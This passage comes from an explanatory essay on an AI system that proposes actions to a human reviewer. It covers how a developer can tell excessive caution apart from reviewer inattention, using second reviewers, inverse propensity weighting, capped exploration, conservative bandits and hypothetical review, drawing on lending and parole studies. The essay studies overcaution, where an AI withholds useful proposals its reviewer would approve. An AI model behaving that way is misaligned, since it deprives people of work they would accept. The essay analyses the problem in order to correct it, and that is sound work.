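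A second reviewer can distinguish the three situations by judging two random samples, one of suppressed proposals and one of proposals the first reviewer approved. The table assumes that the second reviewer reads everything and applies the first reviewer's real standard.

| Situation | Second reviewer accepts, of 40 suppressed | Second reviewer rejects, of 40 approved | First reviewer would approve, of 40 suppressed |
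|---|---|---|---|
| Good learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive caution | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 10 | About 6 | 25 |

The last column shows that the usual reviewer's verdicts on suppressed proposals can't distinguish excessive caution from inattention. Samples of 40 are large enough here because chance typically changes the counts of 25 and 10 by only about three.

The two reviewers may have different standards. To check, the developer can show the second reviewer some proposals that the first rejected. The first reviewer read those even if generally inattentive, so if the second accepts many of them, she is probably more lenient.

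*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that differences in strictness can also be useful in lending and bail. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants with the same records to two loan officers. The strict officer lends to 50 of every 100 applicants, and 45 repay. The lenient officer lends to the same kinds of people and to 20 more, and 59 of the 70 repay. So 14 of the extra 20, or 70 percent, repay.

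The bank can treat 70 percent as the repayment rate for all applicants with these records only if the difference between the officers' approval rates is unrelated to the applicants' chances of repaying. The paper describes this kind of assumption as too strong for many uses and works out what can be concluded from the data without it. In this example, the bank can conclude only that between 59 and 89 percent of all applicants would repay, because even the lenient officer refused 30, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

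For an AI proposer, a second copy with a lower acceptance threshold is the counterpart of the lenient officer. If the developer randomly assigns tasks to the two copies, the verdicts on the extra proposals show what the stricter copy is missing.

### Random tests and inverse weighting

The proposer can also send the reviewer a random sample of the proposals it would otherwise suppress. Suppose it would suppress 500 proposals a round but sends 2 percent of them anyway. Each of the ten verdicts then represents 50 proposals. If the reviewer accepts six, the developer estimates that she would accept 300 of the 500.

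One round gives too few verdicts to judge the acceptance rate, since the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Ten rounds give 100 verdicts and a standard error of about 5 points, which is enough to distinguish an acceptance rate of 62.5 percent from 50 percent, the point at which proposals stop being worth making. But those 100 verdicts are spread across ten risk bands, and ten verdicts per band provide little information about any one band. The developer will therefore usually learn that the proposer is too cautious before learning which bands are affected.

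Statisticians call the general method inverse propensity weighting. It estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one:

estimated value = (1/n) × sum of [π(a)/π₀(a)] × r.

Here n is the number of recorded cases, r is the reward in each case, π₀(a) is the old policy's probability of choosing the recorded action, and π(a) is the new policy's probability of choosing it. The correction for patrol frequency in crime records used the same idea.

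The weights matter most when the proposer is more likely to test some proposals than others. Suppose it tests 10 percent of 100 borderline proposals and 1 percent of 400 risky ones, and the reviewer would accept 80 percent of the borderline proposals and 20 percent of the risky ones. On average, she accepts 8 of the 10 borderline proposals tested and 0.8 of the 4 risky ones, so the unweighted acceptance rate is 63 percent. Counting each borderline verdict 10 times and each risky verdict 100 times gives 80 + 80 = 160 acceptances out of 500, or 32 percent, which is the true rate for all 500 proposals.

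### Proposals with no chance of a test

No weight can correct for a proposal that the system never sends, just as none can for a district that police never patrol.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the resulting error doesn't shrink as data accumulate. In the paper's example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. Suppose 60 percent of the bad policy's choices are actions that the old policy never took, and each would earn −1. Those choices contribute −0.6 to its average, but the formula counts them as zero. The bad policy therefore appears to earn −0.1, the same as the good one, however much data is collected.

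They examine three partial remedies. A learner can rule out all untried actions, estimate their rewards from similar actions, or consider only policies that seldom use them. The third worked particularly well in their experiments. The first and third make a proposer safer, but it will still withhold most of what it withholds now. The second can reduce caution if the actions really are similar. Robust retraining is a more guarded version of the second remedy because it assumes the worst outcome within set bounds.

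If each suppressed proposal has only a very small chance of being tested, the estimate avoids the systematic error but is unreliable. The table covers ten rounds, each with 500 suppressed proposals, and the reviewer would accept 62.5 percent of them.

| Share tested | Verdicts | Times each verdict counts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 10 | 2 points |
| 2% | 100 | 50 | 5 points |
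| 0.2% | 10 | 500 | 15 points |
| 0.02% | 1 | 5,000 | 48 points |

In the last row, one verdict decides whether the estimate is 0 or 100 percent.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that never trying an option can even give a smaller average error than trying it extremely rarely. The error from leaving it out has a limit, while the variance from rare trials doesn't. They prove that trying an option reduces the error if its chance of a trial is above

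1/[μ(m + 1)],

where μ is its chance of success and m is the expected number of times the situation arises. For a situation that arises 50 times and a 62.5 percent chance of acceptance, the figure is 3.1 percent, or one or two trials. They also warn that leaving an option out gives no information about it, and a developer looking for excessive caution needs exactly that information.

The choice of proposals to test also matters. Douglas and colleagues simulated the evaluation of a policy that recommends the ten best of 10,000 items. Testing the ten items with the highest rough estimates was as accurate with 1,000 observations as testing all items equally was with 100,000. A developer should therefore concentrate on proposals that a slightly bolder version of the system would make.

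However, the estimates for suppressed proposals may be the ones that are wrong. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy estimates directly makes the results less precise, and they recommend first pulling each estimate towards the average. For a proposer, this would keep a proposal with an unfairly low estimate from being left out of almost all the tests.

### What random tests cost the reviewer

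Adding ten test proposals a round gives a reviewer who already reads 500 proposals 2 percent more to read. If the proposer is too cautious, she rejects about four of the ten. If the proposer has learned well, she rejects all ten, and its earnings fall from 187.5 to 182.5 a round.

Frequent bad proposals might also make her more tolerant. If she compares proposals with those in the previous round, as in the earlier example with k = 0.5, ten tests with an average risk of 0.75 raise the average risk she sees from 0.25 to 0.26. This raises each proposal's chance of acceptance by half a percentage point. Real reviewers may react more strongly, so it makes sense to check whether their verdicts on ordinary proposals change once the tests begin.

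The risk of wrong approvals is a more serious objection. An inattentive reviewer would approve about six of the ten tests, about four of which she would have rejected on a careful reading. The developer should therefore have a second reviewer check some of her approvals before any random tests start.

### Exploration in lending and parole data

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a lender that never tests its refusals. A new bank makes a profit if borrowers repay at least 70 percent of its loans. It first lends only to applicants above a chosen credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820. It then fits a model to the repayments and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70 percent. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was practically useless, even with a sample of 10,000 applicants.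 Lower first cut-offs could lead to a nearly ideal rule.

A bank can provably stay too strict forever. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If a bank uses one of these methods, starts out too strict, and its model is right about every borrower it funds, retraining never leads it to fund anyone it previously refused.

The proposed remedy gives every applicant some chance of a loan. In one version, the bank funds everyone whose score s is at least zero and funds the others with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An applicant with a score of −2 then has a 12 percent chance, and one with a score of −4 has about a 2 percent chance.

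Kilbertus and colleagues tested this on records from Broward County, Florida, treating release on parole as the decision and rearrest within two years as the outcome. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring methods had the better total, even counting their losses from exploration. The researchers acknowledge that the records themselves probably lacked some outcomes. Real exploration would also have meant releasing people who the model predicted would reoffend. The researchers reject fully random decisions as unethical in such cases.

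Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit the damage in every round. The lender sets a cap on the share of its loans that may go to bad risks and explores only as far as the cap allows, even if every exploratory loan fails:

exploratory cases = ordinary acceptances × (cap − usual share of bad cases)/(1 − cap).

A developer could use the same formula to limit rejections. With 500 ordinary proposals, a rejection rate of 12.5 percent and a cap of 15 percent, the proposer could add up to 14 tests a round. If the reviewer rejected all 14, the overall rate would be 14.9 percent.

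Keswani and colleagues tested the method with a 15 percent cap on two datasets, starting from biased records. One dataset covered about 251,000 Californians and used an income above $50,000 as a proxy for creditworthiness. The other covered 1,000 German borrowers. Each good loan earned 200 and each bad loan lost 500. The table shows average revenue per round, in thousands.

| Method | Income data | German credit |
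|---|---|---|
| Ideal model, trained on representative outcomes | 75.7 | 9.7 |
| No deliberate exploration | 71.1 | 8.7 |
| Capped exploration with the same fairness rule | 73.0 | 8.3 |
| Capped exploration, best version | 74.7 | 9.4 |
| Kilbertus and colleagues' method | 44.9 | 9.7 |

The second and third rows are the closest comparison. Exploration raised revenue slightly on the income data and lowered it slightly on the German data. The standard errors for capped exploration were about 12 and 4, so neither difference is good evidence of a real effect. Kilbertus and colleagues' method earned as much as the ideal model on the German data, but 24 percent of its loans there went to bad risks. The results suggest that limited exploration can cost little revenue, but they don't suggest that it brings large gains. Keswani and colleagues concede that a loan someone can't repay may damage that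 person's finances and credit record.

Random tests work poorly for decisions that seldom arise. If the calendar assistant considers the Monday meeting once a week, a 2 percent chance of testing it gives about one test every 50 weeks. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that exploration needn't be random and could follow a rule such as accepting every nth case. The assistant could try again 12 weeks after the last rejection, which in the manager's case would be in April.

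### Optimistic estimates and limits on losses

Random tests include hopeless proposals as well as promising ones. Jiang and colleagues' lending rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, is more selective. In the model of the proposer, each risk band has 50 verdicts from the first round. With a bonus of two standard errors, the proposer would raise its risk limit from 0.5 to 0.65. If the reviewer had become more lenient, she would approve enough of these additional proposals to justify making them.

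The proposer would still avoid the riskier bands. A band with 25 percent acceptance gets a bonus of 12 points, for a total of only 37 percent. The bonus depends on the number of verdicts, not their age, because the method assumes that the relation between cases and outcomes never changes. A developer could make old verdicts count for less. If each verdict lost half its weight every ten rounds, the bonus would reach 25 points after about 21 rounds, and the proposer would try the band again.

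Another approach limits the total loss from exploring. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but must not let revenue fall more than 10 percent below its current level at any time. Their learner has a default option with a known average reward. It tries something else only if its total reward would stay above 90 percent of what the default would have earned, even on a pessimistic estimate. Each use of the default increases the amount that later experiments can lose.

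Suppose a proposer normally earns 187.5 a round and must keep at least 99 percent of that, or 185.625. An ordinary round adds the difference, 1.875, to its budget. A round with ten failed tests earns 182.5 and takes 3.125 from the budget. The proposer therefore needs two ordinary rounds before its first tests. If the tests succeed, they add to the budget and the proposer can test more often.

Wu and colleagues prove that saving the whole budget before exploring multiplies the learner's worst-case regret, while alternating between saving and exploring only adds a term to it. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to options with shared features, so that a learner can use results from one option to judge another. Some loss has to be allowed because, according to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learner can't explore and also guarantee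 that it will never fall behind the default.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) suggests uses in health care and investment, where losses beyond the baseline may be intolerable. But these limits apply to total reward, so they protect better against a long run of small losses than against one disaster. If the reward counts only the reviewer's verdicts, a disastrous action that the reviewer approved also counts as a success.

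### Keeping old rejections

Keeping every past rejection in the training data prevents forgetting, as the permanent store of danger states does, but it also keeps training the system on standards the reviewer has since dropped.

Estimates based on more old rejections take longer to correct. After four rejections, the calendar assistant puts the chance of acceptance at 48 percent, and a single acceptance raises it to 53 percent. If the manager had rejected the move 20 times, the estimate would be 18 percent, and she would have to accept the move 17 times to bring it above 50.

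Kilbertus and colleagues trained some models only on data from the latest policy and others on data from all earlier policies. With the right weights, data from several policies still give correct estimates on average. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest favouring data from recent policies that resemble the current one. But the population in their experiments never changed. Inverse weighting can't correct for verdicts that the reviewer would no longer give, because it only adjusts for which proposals the system sent.

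Storing a date and a reason with each rejection would help distinguish temporary objections, such as "a colleague is in training until March", from lasting ones, such as "this would delete our only backup". Asking for a reason every time would annoy reviewers, so a developer might have the system ask only when another rejection would push a type of proposal below the threshold.

### Judging proposals that nobody will carry out

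In hypothetical review, people judge actions that will not take place. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) tested this with an agent that had to stay out of a trap. People labelled synthetic examples of behaviour, and a model learned from their labels to recognize unsafe states. The model identified every unsafe state in the test data, although the agent had visited none during training. With other methods, people could label only states that the agent had reached. Those agents tended to avoid the trap in training, so their models didn't learn about unsafe states, and the agents often crashed after deployment.

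A proposer could likewise show its reviewer a few suppressed proposals each week, marked as hypothetical, and ask which she would approve. In April, the calendar assistant would learn about Monday mornings from one question. The method works even if the system has stopped drafting such proposals, because a person or another model can write them. A careless answer has no immediate effect, but training on it would carry the mistake into later proposals.

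People may answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. They might be generous because approval has no consequences, or dismissive because they don't need the result. The trap experiment doesn't show how large this difference would be for a reviewer at work. A developer could measure it by sending a random half of 400 harmless proposals for real approval and presenting the rest as hypothetical. If the reviewer approved 75 percent of the hypothetical proposals but only 62.5 percent of the real ones, her hypothetical approval rate would be too high by about 12.5 percentage points. The developer would still have to assume that the same correction held for dangerous proposals, which can't go through the real half of the test.

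### Matching the method to the stakes

The choice depends mainly on what happens if the reviewer approves a bad proposal.

| Result of a wrong approval | Example | Way to test suppressed proposals | Old rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Moving a meeting | Random or scheduled tests | Let them lose weight over time |
| Costly but limited | A small loan | A few tests under a cap, once a second reviewer has checked the first | Keep them with dates and reasons |
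| Grave or permanent | Deleting the only copy of a database | Hypothetical review only | Keep them until a person decides that the reason no longer applies |

A developer should sort proposals by possible harm before looking at their estimated chance of approval. A meeting change with a 5 percent chance is safe to test, while a command that might destroy data isn't, even at 45 percent.

At the highest stakes, testing can't provide enough evidence. Suppose a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a useful action does good. The action is worth proposing only if it turns out well at least 99.9 percent of the time. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 trials with no failures. For such actions, it is reasonable to leave the proposer too cautious and accept the loss of some useful proposals.
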